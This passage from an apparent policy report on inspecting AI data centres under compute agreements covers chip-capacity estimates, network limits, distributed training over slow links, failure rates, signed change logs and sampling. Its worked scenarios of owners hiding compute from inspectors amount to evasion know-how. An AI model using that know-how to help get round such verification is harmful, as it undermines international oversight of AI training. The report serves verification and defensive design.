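Operators already collect most of these readings for their own use. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, has a controller on each Vera Rubin rack that gathers data on power, coolant flow and temperature. An inspectorate could ask for these records, but the operator controls the software and could alter the data, so the inspectorate would need to check at least a sample against readings from its own instruments. Baker and colleagues note that someone still has to design or find suitable sensors for verification,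 as well as server enclosures that reveal or resist tampering.

### Models and robots in data halls

Inspectors at a new AI hall may be able to start their baseline from a computer model instead of paper drawings. Vertiv has released 3D planning models of its equipment for GB300 halls. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a design for Vera Rubin halls whose engineers tested the electrical system and airflow in computer models before construction. If an operator has such a model, inspectors can compare it with their first scan, as the IAEA does with an operator's model of a nuclear plant.

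Robots have also mapped or patrolled some data halls. In 2011, IBM researchers described an inexpensive robot that could navigate an unfamiliar data center, map its layout and record temperatures. Novva, a data-center company in Utah, has used Boston Dynamics' Spot robots for patrols and temperature checks. Quiter and colleagues fitted the same type of robot with a laser scanner for nuclear inspections, so using Spot to laser-scan a data center seems technically feasible.

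Neither robot's job was to look for undeclared changes. Racks can also be hard to scan because many cabinets have perforated doors. Some laser pulses bounce off the metal and others pass through the holes, which blurs the door's surface in the scan. Inspectors could ask the operator to open the doors, but the scan would then record details of the equipment that the operator may want to keep secret. A scan with the doors closed is enough to show where the cabinets are, and inspectors can photograph the trays in a few of them separately.

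### Converting an older hall

An owner might leave the declared AI hall alone and convert a different one. Most older data halls are air-cooled and cannot power or cool a 125 kW rack without major work. DataCentreNews UK describes designs for converting existing facilities, developed jointly with Nvidia, that reach 40 kW per rack with air cooling and 73 kW with liquid cooling, compared with 132 to 142 kW in purpose-built halls.

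An operator can work within those limits by putting fewer accelerators in each rack. At the example building's 1.7 kW per accelerator, a 40 kW rack could power about 23 and a 73 kW rack about 42. Reproducing the whole 20 MW hall would take 500 racks at 40 kW or 274 at 73 kW, and that much floor space would be hard to hide. However, 25 air-cooled racks at 40 kW would need only 1 MW and could hold about 575 accelerators, half as many as in the earlier example of 16 added racks, with no coolant pipes for inspectors to find.

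Such an AI cluster can stand beside ordinary computers in an existing room, as three layouts in Schneider Electric's *3818 kW, Tier III, NAM, Chilled Water, Liquid-Cooled & Air-Cooled AI Clusters* show. If a declared site also has conventional halls, inspectors would need access to those too, at least to check how much power each rack can draw.

A conversion can be quick. xAI installed the original Colossus in a former appliance factory. According to xAI and Nvidia, building the facility and the computer took 122 days, and training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. The whole project would have fit between two yearly inspections, although few companies have matched xAI's speed, and converting a factory differs from converting an old data hall. An inspectorate that learned of the project only when the racks arrived would have had less than three weeks to react before training began.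 It would have had more time if someone had been watching for the earlier work on power and cooling.

### Faster accelerators at the same power

In the last case, the owner of the example building replaces every accelerator with the Rubin chips used in the Vera Rubin rack and keeps the IT load at 20 MW.

A chip's computing speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Nvidia lists a Rubin chip at 17.5 petaflops for 8-bit training, where one petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts this at about 3.5 times the speed of a GB200 chip, which implies about 5 petaflops for the GB200. At 16 bits the difference is smaller, with 4 petaflops for the Rubin chip and about 2.5 for the GB200.

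Published chip speeds are not always directly comparable, because some are calculated with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications and doubles the figure. Lenovo lists 9 petaflops at 8 bits with sparsity for the B300, the chip in the GB300 generation. Nvidia's training figure for Rubin, 17.5 petaflops, does not include sparsity. Comparing the two figures directly would make Rubin's speedup over the B300 look half as large as it is.

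The new racks use more power, so fewer of them fit within 20 MW. At Supermicro's figure of 227 kW per rack, 88 racks fit. Nvidia says a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 of the chips, which is 2.5 kW per chip or 180 kW per rack. At that figure, 111 racks fit within 20 MW.

| | Declared hall | 88 racks at 227 kW | 111 racks at 180 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT load | 20 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| Accelerators | 11,520 | 6,336 | 7,992 |
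| 8-bit capacity, in thousands of petaflops | 57.6 | 110.9 | 139.9 |
| Change in 8-bit capacity | | 1.9 times | 2.4 times |
| 16-bit capacity, in thousands of petaflops | 28.8 | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Change in 16-bit capacity | | 0.9 times | 1.1 times |

A Siemens design implies a result between the two. It has 32 groups of racks with a total IT load of about 103 MW. If each group has 1,152 accelerators, as in Supermicro's design, the load is 2.8 kW per accelerator, and 20 MW would power 99 racks.

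The hall's 8-bit capacity roughly doubles while the number of accelerators falls by 31 to 45 percent. An inspector who only counted accelerators would conclude that the owner had scaled back. At 16 bits, capacity barely changes, so an agreement that limits computing power also has to specify the number format. Developers have been moving large training runs from 16-bit to 8-bit and even smaller formats, so the 8-bit gain is more relevant.

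The room could look much the same afterward. Nvidia designed the new racks to fit into the floor space of existing data centers, and the old rows have more positions than the owner now needs. The owner could leave 49 or more of the old cabinets standing empty, and a laser scan would still show 160 cabinets in the same rows. The hall would produce the same total heat, so the chillers outside would not need to change.

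Some differences would be visible up close. GIGABYTE's Vera Rubin rack has four tall 110 kW power shelves, while HPE's GB300 rack has eight thin 33 kW shelves. The Vera Rubin compute trays have no fans. The design in Data Centre Magazine also raises the supply to 480 volts, so a hall that runs at 415 volts could need new transformers. A photograph of an open rack would probably reveal the change, but only if inspectors knew what the old shelves and trays looked like and the owner had not disguised the new ones.

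The owner might instead fill all 160 racks with the new chips and limit each rack to 125 kW, if the chips run reliably at such low power. If their speed fell in proportion to their power, the hall would have the computing capacity of about 111 racks at 180 kW, or 2.4 times its declared 8-bit capacity. Chips often lose less speed than that when an operator reduces their power, so the real capacity could be higher, up to the 3.5 times that all 11,520 chips would provide at full speed.

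A rack's format, like its outline, is a poor guide to what the rack contains. In Nvidia's current family, racks with 72 accelerators have the same basic frame as racks with only ordinary processors or storage. A related version with that frame can hold up to 256 Rubin chips.

For a hall that uses a single type of accelerator, the relationship is

C = P × f / p

where C is the total computing capacity, P is the electrical power available, f is the speed of one accelerator and p is the power it uses, including its share of the rack. Inspectors can measure P, and the floor space sets a separate limit on the number of racks. But f/p depends on the chip. It is 2.9 petaflops per kilowatt for the declared accelerators at 8 bits and 7 for Rubin at Nvidia's 2.5 kW.

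Inspectors can therefore work out a building's maximum computing capacity from the shape of the room and its power supply only if they know the type of chip. If they cannot confirm the type, the cautious course is to assume the most efficient accelerator available. For the example building in late 2026, they would treat a declared 57,600 petaflops as a possible 140,000, and revise the higher figure whenever a more efficient chip goes on sale.

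## Checking for new network connections between accelerators

The model clause for the example building requires notice before the owner connects the hall's accelerators to accelerators elsewhere, but not before the owner connects racks inside the hall to each other. Suppose the owner has declared 160 separate racks used only to answer users' questions. Because of this gap, the owner could run new cables between the racks and turn the hall into a training site without giving notice or adding accelerators. As at Fordow, only the connections would change. Some proposals for AI agreements therefore limit connections but not the number of chips.

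### Why training needs faster links than serving users

Scher and Thiergart work out the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, many groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the model and work on different text at the same time. After each batch of text, every group has a correction for every parameter, known as a gradient. The groups have to average their gradients before they start the next batch. At 2 bytes per parameter, one set of gradients takes up

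405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB

A batch takes about 6.2 seconds, so each group has to send about 131 GB per second and receive as much, which is a heavy load even for a fast network. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) write in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that synchronizing this often causes significant slowdowns.

A group that serves users mostly exchanges text. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and 17 bits are enough to identify one. At Meta's published speeds, 128 accelerators can read about 40,000 tokens (85 KB) of users' prompts per second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

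### Pods with slow links between them

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the bandwidth of links that leave a group of 128 chips, or pod. Links inside a pod could run at 400 Gb/s or more, but the link out of it would carry only about 1 Mb/s. A physical switch on the network equipment would select the high or the low speed. Inspectors could check the switch's position in person or by camera, without needing access to the operator's code, models or data.

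The 1 Mb/s figure already takes some cheating into account. Scher and Thiergart assume that an operator could make the gradients 100 times smaller and send them 100 times less often, which reduces 131 GB per second to 13.1 MB per second. They then divide by another 100, so that even training with these reductions would run about 100 times too slowly. The result is 131 KB per second, or roughly 1 Mb/s, which is still enough for the 85 KB of text.

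Loading Llama 3.1 405B through such a slow link would take 75 days, so the operator would need high speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Services that produce images or video might exceed the limit. The pods would also need shielding against radio signals, because a hidden device as fast as a 5G phone could carry about 500 times the permitted traffic.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss building the limit on connections into the hardware. In the "fixed set" version, each chip can communicate at high speed only with a preset group of other chips, and it stops working if it detects tampering. In a looser version, chips check each other's cryptographic identities, and a regulator can raise or lower how many may connect. Inspectors would have fewer cables to trace, but they would have to trust the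 chips' security. Accelerators fail regularly in large clusters, so chips need replacing, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how a fixed set could securely accept a replacement.

A cruder option needs no new chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, suggests removing the fast cables between racks or using simple devices to check that each rack's traffic stays below about 100 KB per second. It estimates that a rack serving users takes in only about 20 KB per second, based on the amount of text Google processes.

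### The size of a new network

Suppose the owner of the example building secretly decides to connect all 11,520 accelerators at full speed, with one 400 Gb/s port for each. The usual design is a tree of switches. In a tree with two layers, each bottom switch uses half of its k ports for accelerators and the other half for links to the top layer. Each top switch has one link to every bottom switch, so there can be at most k bottom switches. The tree can therefore serve

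k × k/2 = k²/2 accelerators

A third layer raises the limit to k³/4. For switches with 64 ports, *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* (2026) gives the two limits as 2,048 and 65,536, so the example building needs three layers:

- **Bottom:** 11,520 / 32 = 360 switches
- **Middle:** 360 switches, because each also has 32 ports facing down
- **Top:** 11,520 / 64 = 180 switches, because all their ports face down

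That makes 900 switches. There are 11,520 links from the accelerators to the bottom layer and as many between each pair of adjacent layers, or 34,560 in all. (A real network would need slightly more switches, because 11,520 does not divide evenly into the tree's standard blocks.) Each end of an optical link needs a transceiver, a plug that converts electrical signals to light and back, so the owner would need 69,120 of them if every link were optical. If 20 switches fit in a rack, the switches alone would fill 45 racks, which inspectors would be very unlikely to miss.

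A slower network can be much smaller. The accelerators in a rack already have fast links to each other, so they can share a few ports that lead out of the rack:

| 400 Gb/s ports per rack | Share of full bandwidth | Layers | Switches | Links | Time to send 810 GB out of a rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 100 percent | 3 | 900 | 34,560 | 0.2 seconds |
| 36 | 50 percent | 3 | 450 | 17,280 | 0.5 seconds |
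| 12 | 17 percent | 2 | 90 | 3,840 | 1.4 seconds |
| 1 | 1.4 percent | 2 | 8 | 320 | 16 seconds |

A network with half the bandwidth needs half the equipment. At a sixth of the bandwidth, it needs only a tenth of the switches, because two layers of switches are enough to connect 1,920 ports. With one port per rack, it would need only eight switches, which would fit in one cabinet, but the racks would take 16 seconds to exchange the gradients from a batch that takes 6.2 seconds to compute. If they computed and communicated at the same time, training would take about 2.6 times as long as on a fast network. A company would find that expensive, but a state determined to break an agreement might accept it.

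Newer switches shrink the network further. According to *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026), a switch with a capacity of 102.4 Tb/s can provide 256 ports of 400 Gb/s. Two layers of such switches are enough to connect the whole hall at full speed, and the number of switches falls from 900 to 135. Just one of these switches could connect all 160 racks at one port each.

Owners can also save switches by building several smaller networks, or planes, side by side. Six planes, each with 12 ports per rack, would give the example building its full bandwidth with 540 of the 64-port switches, although traffic between planes would have to cross over inside a rack. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes such a design, which can connect more than 10,000 endpoints with two layers at a much lower cost than a three-layer tree. An inspectorate should therefore base the number of switches it looks for on the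 models currently on sale, and update that number as switches improve.

### Counting, tracing and reading

Counting switches would reveal any of the larger networks, but it would be less reliable for a network with one to eight switches, because every hall has some ordinary switches for storage and management. Inspectors could count the ports in use on the racks instead. If the owner has declared one slow link per rack, the fast ports should be empty, and inspectors could cover them with seals.

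Seals on empty ports are less useful at a site with a declared training network, where most ports are in use. There, inspectors need to know whether the cables still lead where the declaration says. To trace one, they can ask a technician to unplug it and see which port at the other end loses its signal. Suppose the owner has redirected 160 of the 34,560 links to a hidden group of accelerators. By the formula for sampling racks, the number of links to trace for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one is

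34,560 × (1 − 0.05^(1/160)) ≈ 641

Checking this sample takes about 21 hours at two minutes per link. If the owner has redirected only ten links, inspectors need a sample of nearly 9,000. Inspectors should therefore trace every cable at the hall's few entry points and sample the rest. As with racks, the declared list may be incomplete, so they should draw the sample from the ports they find on the equipment.

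Software can map the network much faster. O'Gara and colleagues note that operators already have management programs that show in detail how a cluster is connected. But the operator controls these programs, and O'Gara and colleagues doubt that they could be secured against tampering at low cost. Each switch or network card has information only about the devices directly connected to it. Inspectors could collect a list of these connections from each device and check that every link appears twice, once from each end. They could then trace a few hundred cables by hand to test whether the lists are accurate. The result describes the network only as it was when the lists were collected, because an operator can rearrange some networks by software in minutes.

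### Measuring traffic at the building's edge

A cable that leaves the building may be legitimate, since users' questions have to reach the building. Inspectors could measure how much data passes through it. Splitting ordinary training of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B between two buildings would require about 1,000 Gb/s in each direction. At Meta's text-generation speeds, the example building would produce about 720,000 tokens per second. A service that sends each token to the user separately adds about 200 bytes of overhead per token, so the outgoing traffic would be about 1.2 Gb/s, which a simple meter could easily distinguish from training traffic.

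Measuring the amount of traffic between buildings would not detect training that communicates much less than usual. With the ten-thousandfold reduction that Scher and Thiergart assume, the traffic would be only about 0.1 Gb/s, which could go unnoticed among the answers sent to users. Inspectors would then have to check the content of the data as well as its volume.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to do this without giving the inspectorate the data. Their device would sit on every link between the data center and the outside world and work in four steps:

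1. It removes or randomizes details of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, such as the exact timing of each packet.
2. It calculates a hash of the contents, a short code that practically always changes if the contents change.
3. It sends only the hash to the inspectorate, through an optical splitter that lets the operator check that nothing else is leaving.
4. Later, the inspectorate picks hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work.

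If the operator had misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the site handles.

The device has not yet been demonstrated in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues also estimate that up to about 40 Mb/s of hidden data could still leave a cluster of 200,000 GPUs within the model's answers. More importantly for the example building, taps at the edge don't measure traffic between racks, so their readings might stay the same even if the owner installed all 900 switches.

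### Training over slow links

All these limits work only if training continues to need much more communication than serving users does. Research has already narrowed the gap. Scher and Thiergart's limit between pods is 1 Mb/s because they allow for better methods. Without that allowance, it would have been about 10 Gb/s.

Much of the progress comes from DiLoCo, a method Google researchers introduced in 2023. Each group of accelerators trains alone for many batches before the groups combine their results. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that groups can go up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. The loss grows with the number of groups. Splitting a run among eight groups is like losing a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation.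 By the same rule, 160 racks training separately would need about 2.7 times as much.

The evidence became stronger in 2026. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections and that was broadly competitive with similar models trained at single sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 Gb/s. In a simulation with eight data centers, the paper's method needed 0.84 Gb/s, compared with 198 Gb/s for ordinary training. In real training runs, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1 percent with the new method and 64.4 percent with ordinary training.

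These models are much smaller than the most advanced ones. However, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that the method performs better relative to ordinary training as models grow. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about one-thousandth as much computation as the largest models overall. It attributes the gap mainly to the small amount of hardware such projects can gather. An owner with 11,520 accelerators in one hall would not face that limit.

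The results are a serious problem for any rule that only restricts fast connections between buildings, because an ordinary commercial internet connection might be enough for training across them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that training over 100 Mb/s links costs about three times as much as training at one site. The limit of 1 Mb/s per pod is less vulnerable because it is a hundred times lower. But it can't be tightened much further, because the pods need most of that bandwidth to serve users.

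Reinforcement learning also weakens the distinction. The model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the best ones. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which the racks can produce just as they produce answers for users. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that communication limits alone probably would not slow reinforcement learning much.

### Fast networks at sites that serve users

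The other half of the premise, that serving users needs only slow links, is also becoming less true. Large services now often divide each request between two groups of accelerators. The first group reads the prompt and has to send its working memory of it, known as the KV cache, to the second group, which writes the answer. *Lynx* (2026) gives an example of 23.5 GB for one request, which takes about 2 seconds to send at 100 Gb/s and half a second at 400 Gb/s. At 1 Mb/s it would take more than two days.

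*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) calls this division standard for large services and says it keeps them dependent on fast scale-out networks, although newer models may need less data per request. *ARK* (2026) lists systems that work this way, including Nvidia's Dynamo software and the system behind the Kimi chatbot. Microsoft (2026) designed its Maia 200 accelerator for serving users but can connect up to 6,144 of them in one cluster. A fast network is therefore no longer good evidence that a site is for training.

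Some of these services could run within pods. One of the systems in *ARK* divides requests among 96 accelerators, which would fit in a pod of 128. The example building could divide requests within a rack. A full Maia cluster would have to be split into 48 pods. If an agreement allowed larger pods so that services could run efficiently, each pod could also train a larger model.

Re-verification can still work at a site with a declared fast network, because inspectors are checking whether the connections match the declaration. The model clause should require the owner to give notice before adding or speeding up connections between racks, as well as connections to other buildings. But if the owner starts training over cables that were declared for serving users, inspectors will not find any change by counting or tracing cables. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps inside the data center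 to capture data that the accelerators exchange. The example building would need 160 taps if it had one link per rack. With a full-speed network, it would need 11,520, one for each link between the accelerators and the bottom switches.

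## Keeping a baseline current when hardware is constantly replaced

Counts, scans and cable traces all compare a hall with an earlier record of it, and such comparisons work best where little moves. *The Application of 3D Laser Scanning Techniques for the Efficient Safeguarding* (2010) describes one such place, the stores for natural, depleted and reprocessed uranium at Pierrelatte in France. The operator moves containers there regularly but not often, which makes it impractical to seal the stores, and inspectors cannot seal this type of container individually. They therefore had to check a huge number of containers by hand, which exposed them to radiation. In tests, laser scans showed inspectors which areas had changed since the last visit, so they could concentrate on those. This made inspections much more efficient and cut the radiation dose significantly.

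The study calls such stores "fairly static", but in a data hall technicians replace broken servers and cables every week, and after a few years the owner replaces everything else. If inspectors compared the example building with a year-old list of serial numbers, they would find differences in most of its 160 racks, even if the owner had followed every rule.

### How often parts fail

Developers keep careful records of faults during training, because the accelerators work in step and one fault can stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained Llama 3.1 405B, lists 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The cluster had up to 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate, the example building would have

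419 × (11,520 / 16,384) × (30 / 54) ≈ 164

unexpected interruptions a month.

Newer records point to similar numbers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a South Korean cluster of 504 GPUs, and *SAKURAONE* (2026) covers a Japanese cluster of 800 GPUs. An older account, *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), counts only faults serious enough to crash a server.

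| Source | What the operator counted | Same rate in the example building, per month |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 164 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 99 with eight GPUs per server, 199 with four |
| Lablup | 17 failures in 55 days | 212 |
| *SAKURAONE* | 21 faults in three months | 101 |
| *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* | Crashes of about 2 percent of servers a month | 29 |

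Most faults do not lead to a replacement. *Leto* (2026) cites figures from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, where restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. Some of the other failures needed only a reset. On the Japanese cluster, restarting a server fixed 10 of the 21 faults, and only three required new hardware: a GPU tray, a module for the links between GPUs, and a network transceiver.

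Three replacements in three months on 800 GPUs would mean about 14 a month in the example building. However, three events are too few for a reliable rate, and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 3 to 42. IBM's eight-GPU servers crashed mainly because of the board that holds the GPUs, and in most such cases the vendor had to repair or replace the machine. If every crash led to a repair, the example building would have about 29 repairs a month, which is within the range above, or 72 in a month as bad as IBM's worst.

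The mix of faults also changes between chip generations. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied a US research system over two and a half years and found GPU memory to be more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU. On Meta's newer cluster, memory was the most common cause of interruptions, at 22.9 percent. *Leto* cites a study in which the H100 had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100, perhaps because it has more memory. Technicians cannot replace this memory separately because it is in the same package as the processor. An inspectorate should not assume that last year's pattern of replacements will continue after a refit.

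### Cables, transceivers and planned replacements

Suppose that the example building has a declared training network of the largest size considered earlier, with 34,560 optical links and 69,120 transceivers. SemiAnalysis reports data from Meta in which one common type of transceiver ran for about 550,000 hours between failures. In a 30-day month, the building would therefore have

69,120 × 720 / 550,000 ≈ 90

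failed transceivers. A figure from Alibaba gives a lower estimate. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), 0.057 percent of Alibaba's links between servers and their first switch fail each month. If that rate applied to all 34,560 links, about 20 would fail. The two companies may count different things as failures. Copper cables would lower the number as well, since *SHIFT* (2025) notes that optical transceivers fail more often than copper.

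Hardware is least stable in new halls. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports that a "non-negligible portion" of the optical cables in new clusters malfunction, for example because dust from the construction site gets into the connectors. On the Japanese cluster, the number of faults fell from 13 in the first month of full operation to 5 in the second and 3 in the third. An initial baseline may therefore go out of date fastest just after inspectors record it.

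A working estimate is 120 replacements a month (30 servers and 90 transceivers), or 1,440 a year. The transceiver figure is in the upper half of the range of estimates, and the server figure could be 15 instead of 30.

Planned replacement adds to this. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) assume a six-year life for Google's accelerators when they calculate carbon emissions. Companies use similar periods in their accounts. Since January 2025, Meta has spread the cost of its servers over five and a half years, and Amazon has used five years instead of six for some of its own. These accounting periods suggest the scale of replacement, although they don't determine when a company removes its machines. Replacing 11,520 accelerators over six years means replacing an average of 160 a month, compared with the 120 in the 30 servers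 that break each month.

New generations of chips arrive so quickly that data center owners have a reason to replace their hardware early. Google introduced five generations of training chips between 2017 and 2025, about one every two years, and Nvidia now aims for one a year. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack keeps the basic architecture of its predecessor (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*). But Rubin Ultra, which SemiAnalysis expected in late 2027, uses a new rack for 144 GPU packages. Switching to Rubin Ultra would therefore change the racks and probably the power and cooling connections.

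### One difference that matters among hundreds

Suppose inspectors come every three months with a list of every serial number from their last visit. They find about 360 routine replacements. They also find one new transceiver that connects the hall to an undeclared room, but nothing on its label distinguishes it from the routine replacements. Only one of the 361 differences is worth following up, and investigating them all at half an hour each would take about 180 hours.

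Inspectors need a way to explain routine differences without investigating each one, for example by matching them to the operator's maintenance records. If there are N routine differences and the records explain a share f of them, the share of the remaining differences worth following is roughly

k / (k + N × (1 − f))

where k is the chance that the undeclared change is still on the list after the matching. If it always is, k = 1:

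| Routine differences explained | Routine differences left | Share worth following | Time to investigate all that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 0.3 percent | 180 hours |
| 90 percent | 36 | 2.7 percent | 18.5 hours |
| 99 percent | 3.6 | 22 percent | 2.3 hours |
| 99.9 percent | 0.36 | 74 percent | 40 minutes |

The matching becomes really useful only when the records are about 99 percent accurate, and ordinary maintenance records may fall short of that. The Japanese cluster's fault records came from staff messages on Slack, and the times were too imprecise to calculate how long repairs took.

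Better records also don't help with k. If the owner records the suspicious transceiver as a routine repair, the matching removes it from the list along with the genuine repairs. Inspectors could then have an explanation for every difference and still miss the transceiver, the only one that mattered.

The table also assumes that there is an undeclared change to find. If only one visit in 20 coincides with such a change, then even with 99 percent of routine differences explained, inspectors will investigate about 73 differences for each one that reflects an undeclared change. Most unexplained differences will be typing errors or forgotten entries. An inspectorate should therefore first ask the operator about them, and make accusations only about those the operator cannot explain.

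### Separating slow features from fast ones

Inspectors can avoid many false alarms by using different standards to compare different parts of a facility with the baseline, since a moved wall is suspicious but a server moved to another rack usually is not.

| Feature of the example building | When it normally changes | How to compare it |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, columns and floor | Almost never | Laser scan, by position |
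| Busways, coolant pipes, power cabinets | During a refit | Laser scan and photographs, by position |
| Racks | Every few years | Count and position |
| Servers | About 30 a month | Count by type, and serial numbers |
| Transceivers and cables | About 20 to 90 a month | Count by type, and a sample traced by hand |

For the first two rows, a laser scan is nearly as useful as it was in the uranium stores. Few harmless changes occur there, so inspectors can investigate every change the scan finds. The scan will not reveal a faster server installed in the same rack, which can add capacity without using more power.

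An owner could abuse this sorting by describing an extra rack as temporary storage for parts. Inspectors should therefore count any object that can hold powered accelerators, however often it moves.

### Counting items instead of mapping them

Some nuclear research sites have a similar problem. Critical assemblies are experimental reactors that run at very low power so that physicists can test different arrangements of fuel. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, their cores are designed to be flexible, and researchers often reposition the fuel. Inspectors would therefore learn very little from a map of last year's core. They can instead count the pieces of fuel, check their identities and measure a sample, because the amount of material should stay the same however the researchers arrange it.

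For a data hall, the corresponding check is a simple balance:

accelerators expected = accelerators at the last visit + arrivals − departures

Suppose the example building has 11,520 accelerators in its racks and 576 spares. In one month, the owner sends away 30 broken servers with four accelerators each and receives 26 repaired or new ones of the same size. The site should now hold 12,096 − 120 + 104 = 12,080 accelerators. If inspectors count 12,152, they have found 72 too many, a full rack's worth, regardless of which racks the extra ones are in.

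A site-wide count would miss accelerators that the owner had moved into a separate room and connected to something else. Inspectors should therefore keep a separate balance for each room, and for each group of chips if an agreement limits connections between groups.

Spares can make the count even weaker. IBM keeps about 10 percent of its servers in reserve. Cui and colleagues project that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover GPU failures, though only a quarter as much if each GPU were available 99.9 percent of the time. Google's Ironwood supercomputer has 9,216 chips, of which 1,024 are free as substitutes when the machine runs four typical large jobs. At 10 percent, the example building would have 1,152 spares, the same number of accelerators as in the 16 undeclared racks considered earlier. The owner could therefore have the accelerators in those racks approved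 as spares.

A spare in a sealed box adds no computing power, but many spares are not in boxes. Salpekar and colleagues describe keeping some GPUs on standby so that a job can restart quickly after a fault. These spares have power and a network connection, so the operator can put them to work at any time. An agreement should count them as installed accelerators and reserve the word "spare" for equipment under seal.

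The number of accelerators away for repair needs a limit too. If 30 servers leave each month and each is gone for three weeks, about 21 should be away at one time. An owner who reports 60 may have a slow supplier, or may be using the other 39 in a different building. On the Japanese cluster, replacements took from days to weeks, so the inspectorate would need the vendor's dates to tell the difference.

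### A signed log of changes

The balance depends on knowing what hardware has arrived and left. The model clause for the example building already requires the operator to report each month the serial numbers of hardware it has installed or removed. It would be more useful for the operator to log each change and send the entry to the inspectorate the same day, for the same reason that the "mailbox" is useful at an enrichment plant.

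Each entry could contain:

- the time and the exact position in the rack
- the type and serial number of the old part and the new one
- the reason for the change, with the fault code if there was one
- the destination of the old part
- a hash of the previous entry, so that nobody can later delete or insert an entry unnoticed
- the operator's digital signature

Much of the information needed to keep a baseline current already exists. NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* shows that the company's management software records each rack under a number and a pair of coordinates. It also shows that an administrator can create this record by typing one line, so the record proves little.

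A signature has the same limitation. It identifies who made the entry and reveals later changes to it, but the entry may have been false from the start. Suppose the owner reports eight healthy servers as broken each month, orders replacements and sends the healthy ones to a secret site. After a year, every change is in the log and every rack in the hall is full, but the secret site has 384 accelerators.

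The inspectorate could look for this in the rate of replacements. If an average of 30 servers a month really break, and the failures are independent, the monthly number will vary with a standard deviation of about √30, or 5.5, so a single month with 38 would not be unusual. But if the owner reported 38 every month, the total for the year would be 456 instead of about 360, and the excess of 96 is about five times the yearly standard deviation of 19.

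This test is weaker because failures are not independent. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers. A few faulty servers can therefore sharply raise the number of failures in a month. The inspectorate also has to learn the normal failure rate, and an owner who exaggerates failures from the first month will make the false rate look normal.

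Fault codes offer another check, since a server that breaks has often reported errors first. But fault and repair records will never match exactly. Some servers only become slow and produce no code. Google's operators can use optical switches to disconnect a defective unit at once and repair it later, so the fault and the repair may have different dates. Some faults never lead to a repair. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes a cluster where links between switches kept failing briefly, and the operators considered fixing them a very low priority because training continued.

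The most reliable evidence comes from someone other than the owner. The inspectorate could ask the manufacturer to confirm which serial numbers it received for repair, and require the owner to keep scrapped accelerators until inspectors have seen them or watched them being destroyed. The owner of the example building would then have to produce the eight servers it claimed were broken, or persuade the manufacturer to lie about them.

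### Checking the log against the floor

Inspectors need to compare the log with the hall in both directions, as financial auditors do with a company's inventory. They first select a sample of log entries and check that the parts are in their recorded positions, then select a sample of positions in the hall and check that the parts there match the log.

Suppose that in one quarter the owner replaces 90 broken servers honestly and exchanges another 18, a full rack's worth, for an undeclared faster model. If the owner logs the 18 as ordinary repairs, then by the sampling formula used for racks, inspectors need to check 17 of the log's 108 entries for a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one of them. If the owner leaves the 18 out of the log, inspectors need to check 442 of the building's 2,880 servers for the same chance, which takes about 15 hours at two minutes each.

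Once inspectors reach a server, an unlogged replacement is easier to prove than a falsely logged one, because its serial number is not in the records. If the owner made a false entry, the number matches, and inspectors have to show that the server is a different model from the one declared. If the owner skipped the log but copied the old server's label onto the new one, inspectors have to test the hardware itself.

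The floor sample should include the spare-parts room, the loading dock and any equipment waiting for repair. Otherwise, the owner could keep undeclared servers on a trolley during the visit and install them afterward.

### New baselines and gradual growth

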